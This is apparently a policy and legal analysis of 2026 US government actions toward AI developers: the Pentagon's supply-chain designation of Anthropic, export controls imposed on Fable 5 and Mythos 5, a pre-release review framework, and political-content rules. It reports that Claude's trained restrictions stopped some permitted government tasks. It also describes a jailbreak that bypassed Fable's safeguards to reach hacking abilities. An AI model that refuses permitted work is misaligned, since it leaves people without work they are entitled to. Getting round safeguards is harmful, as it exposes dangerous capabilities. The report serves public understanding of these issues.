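Lin also held that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand, and that it had misapplied section 3252. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and its claims against agencies that had taken no final action.

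### The D.C. Circuit's reasons

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas's majority opinion relied more on doubts about whether Claude would work than on fear of a hidden attack. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an operation abroad. The majority held that these facts gave the department ample support for finding a security risk that the statute covered.

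The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It found that the department had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and then given the company a fair chance to contest it. On free speech, the majority concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

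The two courts described some of the same events very differently. Lin noted that the CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to the overseas operation. Anthropic's two remaining limits were contractual, and Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them on Pentagon systems. Those findings weaken the reliability argument but don't remove it, because training can still make a model refuse a lawful request.

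The statutes' wording explains part of the difference. Lin held that section 3252, which refers to an "adversary", was aimed at covert acts rather than open disagreements over a contract. Section 4713 covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product's function, which could include a developer that trains a model to refuse tasks. But "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which suggests Congress had hostile acts in mind. Commercial AI models commonly refuse some requests, so a broad reading would let the government treat many developers as supply-chain risks.

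Anthropic made a similar objection on 13 October, when it asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of bad motive. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, also criticises the ruling for widening the definition of a supply-chain risk.

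The full court may take a different view. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, points to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive, and expects it to rehear this one. The case was still open in November.

### Choosing a supplier and using a sabotage law

Nobody disputes that the Pentagon may stop buying Claude. Lin said so in both rulings, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. The Pentagon could have bought a model on its own terms from one of them, though replacing Claude in classified systems would have taken time.

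The legal dispute is about the additional measures. The government's best argument for them is that a defence company might build Claude into a system it sells to the Pentagon. Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with excluded firms, and that Michael had not mentioned the problem in his memorandum. The department could also have written its requirements for AI models into its contracts with defence companies. Either approach would have addressed the concern without calling Anthropic a potential saboteur.

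The label had effects well outside the Pentagon. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about it, and one partner replaced Claude with a competing model for work on a Food and Drug Administration contract. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, but Lin's injunction stopped most of them before anyone could test that estimate. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had continued to grow.

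### The designation as bargaining leverage

On 24 February, Hegseth threatened to impose the designation unless Anthropic signed, which is the clearest evidence that he used it as leverage. Signing could have reduced uncertainty about which missions Claude was available for, but it would have done nothing to prevent sabotage. The ultimatum therefore fits the D.C. Circuit's account of the risk better than it fits Michael's warnings about hidden backdoors.

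The threat did not change Anthropic's position, but it may have affected other companies. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. In April an industry source said contractors feared losing work over their public positions rather than their performance, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Such fears could make a company accept the Pentagon's terms before anyone threatens it, though nobody has shown how often this happens.

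Lin found that officials had used a security power to retaliate against a critic, while the D.C. Circuit found that they had lawfully used a similar power against an unreliable supplier. The case shows that officials can threaten a security designation during a contract negotiation, but because the courts disagree, it does not yet show that the law forbids them to carry out the threat.

It also shows how overlapping powers can weaken a court victory. Lin's rulings blocked the two broadest measures, which were the government-wide ban and the order to contractors to cut all ties. But *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026) pointed out on 3 September that the August judgment left the second designation in place. Anthropic's victory under section 3252 has so far done little for its business with the Pentagon, because the designation under section 4713 still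 excludes it.

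## Export licences and pre-release review as leverage over AI companies

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic covered defence contracts and left the company free to sell to everyone else. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a licensing power that affected all of Anthropic's customers. Ten days after President Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing of AI models, the department told Anthropic that foreign nationals could not use its two newest models without a licence. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide within hours, and the controls lasted 18 days. A senior official has since cited the same power as a reason for companies to submit their models for review.

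### How export control law works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government restrict exports of civilian products that could also help a foreign military. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls, which cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. When an item requires a licence, BIS can grant it, refuse it or attach conditions.

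Under the deemed-export rule, sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign person on American soil counts as exporting it to the country that person comes from. An American firm that shows restricted chip designs to a Chinese engineer in California may therefore need a licence, just as if it had emailed the designs to China. Lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

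BIS usually adds new controls by publishing a rule. It can also send an is-informed letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without public comment. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Secrecy makes sense in those cases, since a public warning would give the buyer time to stock up.

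A company that receives a letter has limited ways to contest it. The 2018 act exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. They can still argue that BIS went beyond its legal powers or violated the Constitution, but it is much harder to argue that a decision was unreasonable. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

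### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection.

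On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, and did not explain the threat.

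In a formal letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model, or giving any foreign national access to it, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied to citizens of allied countries and to Anthropic's foreign employees.

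American citizens and permanent residents could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address shows only roughly where a user is, so it could not have distinguished a foreign student in Boston from an American one. The company therefore suspended access for everyone.

Officials probably wanted this result, since they had asked Anthropic, before sending the letter, to take the models down altogether. Export law does not let the government recall a product from Americans, but the Commerce Department achieved a recall by restricting foreign nationals.

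### Is remote use of a model an export?

The order's legality depends largely on what it controlled. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the clearest candidate is the model's weights, because they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use a model over the internet, so a control on weights alone would have affected some of the company's foreign employees and almost none of its customers.

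Lutnick's letter went further and treated access to the model as a controlled release. But BIS had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, that remote use of software was not an export if the customer received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that a bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access. The House passed it in January 2026, which suggests that members thought BIS lacked this power, though legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

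The government could respond that access to a model can give away the technology inside it. Through distillation, a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of reverse engineering does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

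Another theory is that some individual answers count as technology, for instance if they contain information needed to build controlled hacking software. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would support a ban on all foreign use only if the model's safeguards could not separate dangerous requests from ordinary ones, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

The regulation Lutnick cited also fits poorly, because it deals with military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern about foreign spies, but calls a worldwide restriction on those grounds unprecedented. The other authority Lutnick cited lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In *Letter to Commerce Department on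 Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked whether he had skipped the consultation and public notice that go with that authority. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that an is-informed letter did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, but one of its customers, an American company with staff in Canada called Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, which left the company with much less to sue over. By then the order had already achieved its purpose, even if it was unlawful.

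### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's account on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had broken through the guardrails separating Fable from the hacking abilities of Mythos, and that Amodei refused when officials asked him to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. The administration then acted "reluctantly", he said, and wanted to lift the controls as soon as Anthropic fixed the flaw.

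Sacks thought a bypass that let someone operate a cyberweapon was almost certainly serious. He found Anthropic's refusal inconsistent with its reputation for safety, since the company had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. Officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to a Semafor report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access when the two discussed the jailbreak.

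Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as narrow. According to the company, it had exposed a few minor software vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It also argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new frontier releases.

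Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same vulnerabilities in tests. Fable had shown how to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

Outside experts mostly agreed with Anthropic about the severity. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter arguing that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many of the signatories use such tools to defend networks, so they had an interest in getting the models back. The government has given less evidence for its view. Kessler testified that officials had evaluated the risks themselves and had not acted on a phone call, but he said the assessments were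 the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Even if they did, the safeguards could still have had one serious gap, but the reported finding does not suggest an emergency.

Although their statements suggest more disagreement, the government and Anthropic both accept that officials wanted the model withdrawn and that Anthropic kept it running. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had paused access while it investigated. It is reasonable to ask this of a developer that calls its own model dangerous, but less so on 90 minutes' notice and without details, because the company then has little basis for judging whether the danger is real.

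### What Anthropic gave to get the controls lifted

On 26 June Lutnick allowed organisations on an approved list to use Mythos 5 again, and the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable stayed under the controls until 30 June, when he withdrew them entirely.

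By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and a significant share of computing power for government testing and research. Some of these commitments continued work the two sides were already doing.

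The classifier addressed the officials' complaint. The computing power and research staff went beyond it, although they serve AI security and nobody has shown that officials demanded them. The James Madison Institute warns that pre-release vetting could turn into control in this way, because an administration that can hold up a company's revenue can extract concessions that may begin as sensible safety measures and later extend to speech. The published terms did not extend to speech.

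### Was Anthropic singled out?

The timing made people suspicious because Anthropic was suing the Pentagon over its supply-chain designation. Hegseth welcomed the export controls as proof that he had been right to expel the company from his building "forever". An unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic had made matters worse by asking Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom the administration considered a "radical Democrat", to review Amazon's findings. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

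Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes. The complaint also came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, which had little obvious reason to damage the company, though it develops AI models too. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they fell below the level of Mythos, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration.

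The best evidence against a vendetta toward Anthropic came two weeks later, when OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, takes this to show that the new policy applied to the whole industry rather than Anthropic alone. The government still treated the companies unequally, sending OpenAI a request before its launch but Anthropic a legal order with penalties after its launch. Officials could attribute the difference to Anthropic's refusal to withdraw a model that was already public.

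Hegseth's remark and the comment about Moussouris show hostility, but neither Hegseth nor the source of that comment is known to have made the decision. Test results for rival models would be more useful evidence. The four House members asked Lutnick for those results and for confirmation that his department had held every model to the same standard. If Fable's jailbreak gave users nothing they couldn't get from GPT-5.5, as Anthropic's tests indicate, the official explanation for treating Anthropic differently is weak. Even then, the decision could have been an overreaction to Amazon's warning.

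### Executive Order 14409 and its disclaimer

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The threshold is secret, so a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered.

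The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together. The wait before a public launch could therefore be longer than 30 days. Trump rejected an earlier draft that allowed 90 days over fears that it would slow innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

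Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. An analysis in Just Security points out that the order could not lawfully have created such a system anyway, because it relied on no statute that would allow one. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, observes that the order still builds much of what a mandatory system would need, above all an official test for when a model becomes dangerous.

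The disclaimer limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves every power agencies already had under other laws. The Commerce Department therefore did not breach the order when it required a licence for Anthropic's models ten days later. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights anyone can enforce in court, so a company could not sue the government for ignoring the disclaimer.

### GPT-5.6 and de facto licensing

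OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos. It had planned an open launch but, at the government's request, released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news", and the company added that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly, as quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

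Critics on both the left and the right, including the progressive Center for American Progress, have called the order de facto licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation is friendlier to the technology industry, but its *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes the order as establishing an involuntary preapproval system in practice, and cites the GPT-5.6 release as confirmation.

The critics' strongest evidence came in July, when a congressman asked Kessler, the head of BIS, whether the government could compel the next AI company to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew the export control agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's pathway. Companies can still decline to take part, but he has warned them that BIS might restrict their models if they do.

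| | What the order provides | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part | Voluntary | BIS's head cited its power to restrict models whose developers stay out |
| Which models | The NSA director decides, using a classified test | Before the test was ready, Commerce restricted two models and officials asked OpenAI to limit a third |
| Early access | Developer and government choose partners together | Commerce approved a list of users for Mythos 5 |
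| Length of review | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | 12 days between GPT-5.6's limited release and the reported approval |
| Licensing | Section 3 does not authorise it | Commerce imposed a licence requirement under export law |

Some of this evidence has innocent explanations. Nobody has shown that officials threatened OpenAI, and a company may agree to a short delay because it shares the government's concern. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, Joseph Hoefer, a technology lobbyist, thought the order against Anthropic might be a one-off. That was more plausible in June, before OpenAI's delay and Kessler's testimony.

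The administration has also reportedly asked developers to let American officials test new models before Britain's AI Security Institute does. This is consistent with the order, which puts the government ahead of other trusted partners, and asking to test first is not the same as requiring a licence. But the British institute helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. If it has to wait, American officials could decide whether a model is safe without hearing from the other government best placed to challenge their judgement.

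### The case for secrecy and speed

The agencies finished the framework by their 1 August deadline. The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). An official acknowledged that the document was unclassified but said this did not mean the government would "broadcast" it. The large companies have read it, but most open-source developers have not (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Developers who know what reviewers want can prepare for it during training, so secrecy favours the largest companies.

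The government has good reasons to keep parts of the system secret. If it published its test, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and hostile states would learn which abilities worry American officials most. A public explanation of a jailbreak could help attackers use it before the developer fixes it. Companies will also share unreleased models more readily if officials promise to protect their trade secrets.

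The argument for speed is that normal rulemaking takes months, while developers release new models every few weeks and a working jailbreak can spread online within hours. A government that had to wait for public comment could not stop a model that was helping people attack hospitals. Kessler went further and told Congress he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

These arguments support secret tests and temporary emergency orders, but they don't justify hiding from the public who makes the decision, how a developer can contest it or which law authorises it. Officials can also give their reasons once an emergency has passed. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish an emerging-technology control that lists the technical features of concern, so that all developers would know when they might need a licence.

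### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, which is also suing over the domestic terrorism directives, requested the framework and related records on 7 August. It sued four agencies on 1 September and asked for an injunction to speed up the release. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) seeks the framework's text, the terms on which companies take part, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the programme, but not the classified test.

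In September the government released 132 pages, which Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) describes as revealing the framework only "very partly". On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, replying for all four agencies, withheld all 30 records it had identified, totalling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides. The case was still open in early November.

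One withheld record is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government cited exemptions for classified information, for information that another statute protects, and for privileged internal discussions. The claim about classified information is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August unless only some passages are classified. In that case, the government should normally release the rest. The exemption for internal discussions mainly protects advice that officials give before a decision, so it fits drafts better than a finished framework that the government has already shown to private companies.

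### Charging for permission to export

The administration had already used export licences to raise money. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that selling the H20 chip to China would require a licence, although Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with earlier limits. AMD faced the same requirement for its MI308. That August both companies agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of these chips in China in exchange for the licences. Trump told reporters that he had first asked for 20 percent.

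Trump called the H20 obsolete, and other officials argued that selling weaker chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Those are reasons to grant a licence, but they don't explain the 15 percent charge. The charge does not reduce any risk that the chips would strengthen China's military, and if there was no such risk, the companies should not have needed to pay. This is repurposing, because a power meant to protect national security became a source of revenue.

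The deal also faced two legal objections. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and in 1998 the Supreme Court applied that rule to strike down a harbour charge on exported goods. The 2018 act also forbids any fee in connection with a licence application. The government could reply that the companies had agreed to pay, but their agreement was not very voluntary because the licences depended on it. The companies had little reason to challenge the deal in court, because they would have risked losing the licences, and few others could show that it had injured them. Later that August, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a rule requiring the payment.

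In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent. The next month the administration turned the charge into an import tariff. The chips come from Taiwan, and the new export rules required them to be tested in the United States before going to China, so the government could collect the tariff when they arrived for testing.

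A tariff is easier to defend. The administration used section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which covers imports that threaten national security, rather than the emergency law at issue in the tariffs case it lost in February 2026. The Supreme Court upheld licence fees on imported oil under section 232 in 1976. Critics can still argue that the charge is a tax on exports, since these chips enter the country only because the government requires it.

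### Favouritism and the opportunity for it

The chip deals show that this administration will charge for an export licence, but they are poor evidence of favouritism, because Nvidia and its rival AMD initially accepted the same percentage. There is no evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI paid for the release of their models. No court has found that officials restricted Fable and Mythos for political reasons. Judge Lin's finding of retaliation concerned the Pentagon's designation, and the D.C. Circuit took a different view of a similar Pentagon decision.

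The opportunity for favouritism is much easier to demonstrate. Lutnick could add or remove Mythos users by letter, and the government has not published their names or its criteria. A bank that gets the best tool for finding software flaws weeks before its competitors has an advantage. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving early access to the Republican National Committee but not its Democratic counterpart, or delaying a company's model while letting a rival in which the president's family has invested go ahead. Such worries are harder to dismiss because, as the Brennan Center points out, some AI developers have made large donations to Trump or his projects while lobbying for exemptions from regulation.

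Secrecy also prevents an honest administration from showing that it chose its trusted partners fairly. Officials could publish the partners' names and the selection criteria after each launch, when competitors can no longer exploit them, and keep the technical findings confidential.

One person familiar with the June order told Axios that its ultimate effect would be that companies "will not screw with the White House". The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) suggested that businesses facing similar controls consider whether negotiating would bring faster and better results than suing. That is probably good advice for a single company, but if most companies follow it, courts will have few chances to decide whether using a model from abroad counts as an export.

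## Safety rules and political control of what AI models say

"Safety" in engineering usually means freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) traces how the word's meaning in AI has widened to include both new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder harms, such as the anxiety some people feel after heavy chatbot use.

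Fearnley and Habli think a wider definition of safety helps developers notice harms they would otherwise miss and makes them specify which ones they have dealt with. But it can also make the word too vague to use, and they do not judge whether the change is good overall. John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's institute for AI ethics, complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun".

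The wider meaning of "safety" matters for free speech because a chatbot's output is mostly text. An official can judge an answer biased, misleading or upsetting with only the answer and an opinion about it, whereas showing that a model contributed to a mass poisoning requires evidence of something that happened outside the conversation. California's SB 53 stays close to the engineering definition, since the harm it addresses must involve deaths, serious injuries or property damage. A law that let regulators act against answers that are "unsafe" in the wider sense would let them judge speech directly.

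### The British and American safety institutes

The early remit of Britain's AI Safety Institute included models' influence on democracy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination, according to a description quoted by Fearnley and Habli. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June, the United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

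The American government kept testing political content, however. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. In September CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as the American models it tested. Foreign propaganda is a reasonable concern for a security agency, but whether officials call this work safety or security, they still have to decide which political statements are misleading.

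### China's content rules

Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and Chinese regulators define it to include political content. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require companies to uphold "core socialist values". The measures forbid content that incites people to subvert state power, damages the country's image or undermines national unity, along with terrorist propaganda, pornography and harmful false information.

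In China, the provider of a public AI service that could shape opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed a filing. An American law requiring approval of a chatbot's political answers before launch would face the courts' strong presumption against prior restraints.

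A technical document from February 2024 sets out what companies should test, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. The document lists 31 risks. Eight concern core socialist values and nine concern discrimination. The rest include stealing trade secrets, invading people's privacy and giving unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. Companies must write their own test questions and meet these targets:

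| Test | Minimum number of questions prepared | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Answers across all 31 risks | 2,000 | At least 90 percent acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Refuses at least 95 percent |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | Refuses no more than 5 percent |

Because of the last test, a company cannot pass by making its model refuse every political question. The test's questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, so the model must be able to give acceptable answers as well as refuse.

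The Chinese government made political control an explicit aim from the start, so this is not repurposing in the strict sense. But it shows how one assessment can serve two very different purposes. The same tests check for racist answers and for criticism of the state, and a company that prevents only the racist answers will not pass.

### Political refusals in Chinese models

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, repeating them to allow for random variation. DeepSeek's model refused 36 percent of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused 32 percent, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models refused fewer than 3 percent. When the Chinese models did answer, their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate.

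Chinese models may refuse more often than others because they learn from an internet that the government has already censored. Pan and Xu doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the gap remained when the models were asked in English, for which uncensored training text is plentiful. Deliberate training after this initial stage probably also contributes. The study cannot separate the effect of the 2023 rules from that of older censorship laws, and it covers only a few models, some of them now old. Still, the results are what one would expect if companies had trained their models to pass the government's tests.

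### Buying AI and regulating AI

American law treats the government differently as a customer and as a regulator. An agency can choose a chatbot that avoids political opinions for its own use, but the government generally cannot make a company remove opinions from a product sold to others. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social networks, the Supreme Court said that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own "vision of ideological balance". Courts have not settled how far a chatbot's answers count as its developer's speech, so it is unclear how fully this protection applies to AI.

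Even as a customer, the government normally can't end a contract to punish a contractor for speaking on public issues, and it can't use its money to control what a recipient says outside the funded work. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required American groups to adopt a policy opposing prostitution if they received federal money to fight HIV abroad. The rule made the groups profess a belief, which went beyond controlling how they spent the money.

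Officials can also pressure companies without a law or a contract. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may try to persuade a company but may not coerce it into suppressing speech they dislike.

### The House report on the Biden administration

In December 2024 the Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee published *Censorship's Next Frontier*, which accused the Biden administration of trying to control AI to suppress speech. The staff cited the voluntary commitments AI companies made to the White House in 2023, which included research on avoiding harmful bias, and the emphasis on equity in Executive Order 14110. They also criticised federal grants for tools that detect misinformation.

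This evidence shows that officials wanted AI companies to reduce bias and misinformation and treated both as part of safety. It does not show that any official threatened a company over a chatbot's answers. The committee was still looking for such evidence in March 2025, when its chairman, Jim Jordan, asked 16 technology companies for their communications with the Biden administration about AI.

Critics of the administration often cite Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 produced racially diverse images of German soldiers from the Nazi era. Google explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people and had not allowed for cases where that was plainly wrong. Google had its own commercial reasons for the tuning, so the images are weak evidence of government pressure.

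Under *Vullo*, the commitments look more like persuasion than coercion. A fair objection is that a request is never quite voluntary when it comes from a government that is also writing rules for the industry. This objection applies equally to the Trump administration's voluntary framework for reviewing new models.

The report's concern applies more strongly to the binding part of Biden's order, the requirement that companies report red-team results. The order defined red-teaming to include looking for "harmful or discriminatory outputs", which could cover what a model said about race or sex. But companies only had to report the results, not change their models' answers.

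### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025). It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

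The principles are neutral between left and right, but the order's preamble names only one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion". Its examples, as printed in the Federal Register (2025), include a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but did so for other races. The order also acknowledges that officials should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work when companies sell them to private customers.

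*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, issued by the White House budget office (OMB) in December 2025, explains how agencies should apply the order. Every vendor must supply basic documents, such as its usage policy and a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, and must give users a way to report biased answers. An agency can ask for more, including the hidden instructions that guide a model's answers, its content filters and the results of political bias tests. One such test compares a model's answers to paired prompts on political topics, such as the same request about a Republican and a Democrat.

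If a vendor breaches the principles and refuses to correct the problem, the agency can terminate the contract for default. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) explains that the order also makes the vendor liable for the cost of removing the model, after a reasonable period to comply. The foundation considers the order's implications for Black communities deeply concerning.

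OMB's guidance does not cover national security systems or agencies' regulation of AI they do not use themselves, and it discourages demands for model weights. It expires after two years unless the budget director decides otherwise. Meanwhile, agencies have been adding it to their own rules, and the Department of Energy (2026) made it mandatory across its procurement in May.

Some critics think the guidance is too weak. Lawfare objected that it lets vendors evaluate themselves and gives existing contracts a "free pass". The second objection is somewhat overstated, because under the guidance agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them.

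### The contract clause of October 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, took longer to settle its terms. It published a first draft on 6 March 2026 and a revised one on 17 June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir objected to the June draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

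The final clause is much milder. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA removed the ban on partisan or ideological judgments and most references to the principles. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a model to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. GSA also capped contractors' liability for the cost of removing a model at 25 percent of the value of the affected order.

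Other parts of the clause leave officials a lot of discretion. The government may test a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. It may also suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed performance problems. The clause took effect on 19 October, and GSA planned to add it to its main government-wide contracts in November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

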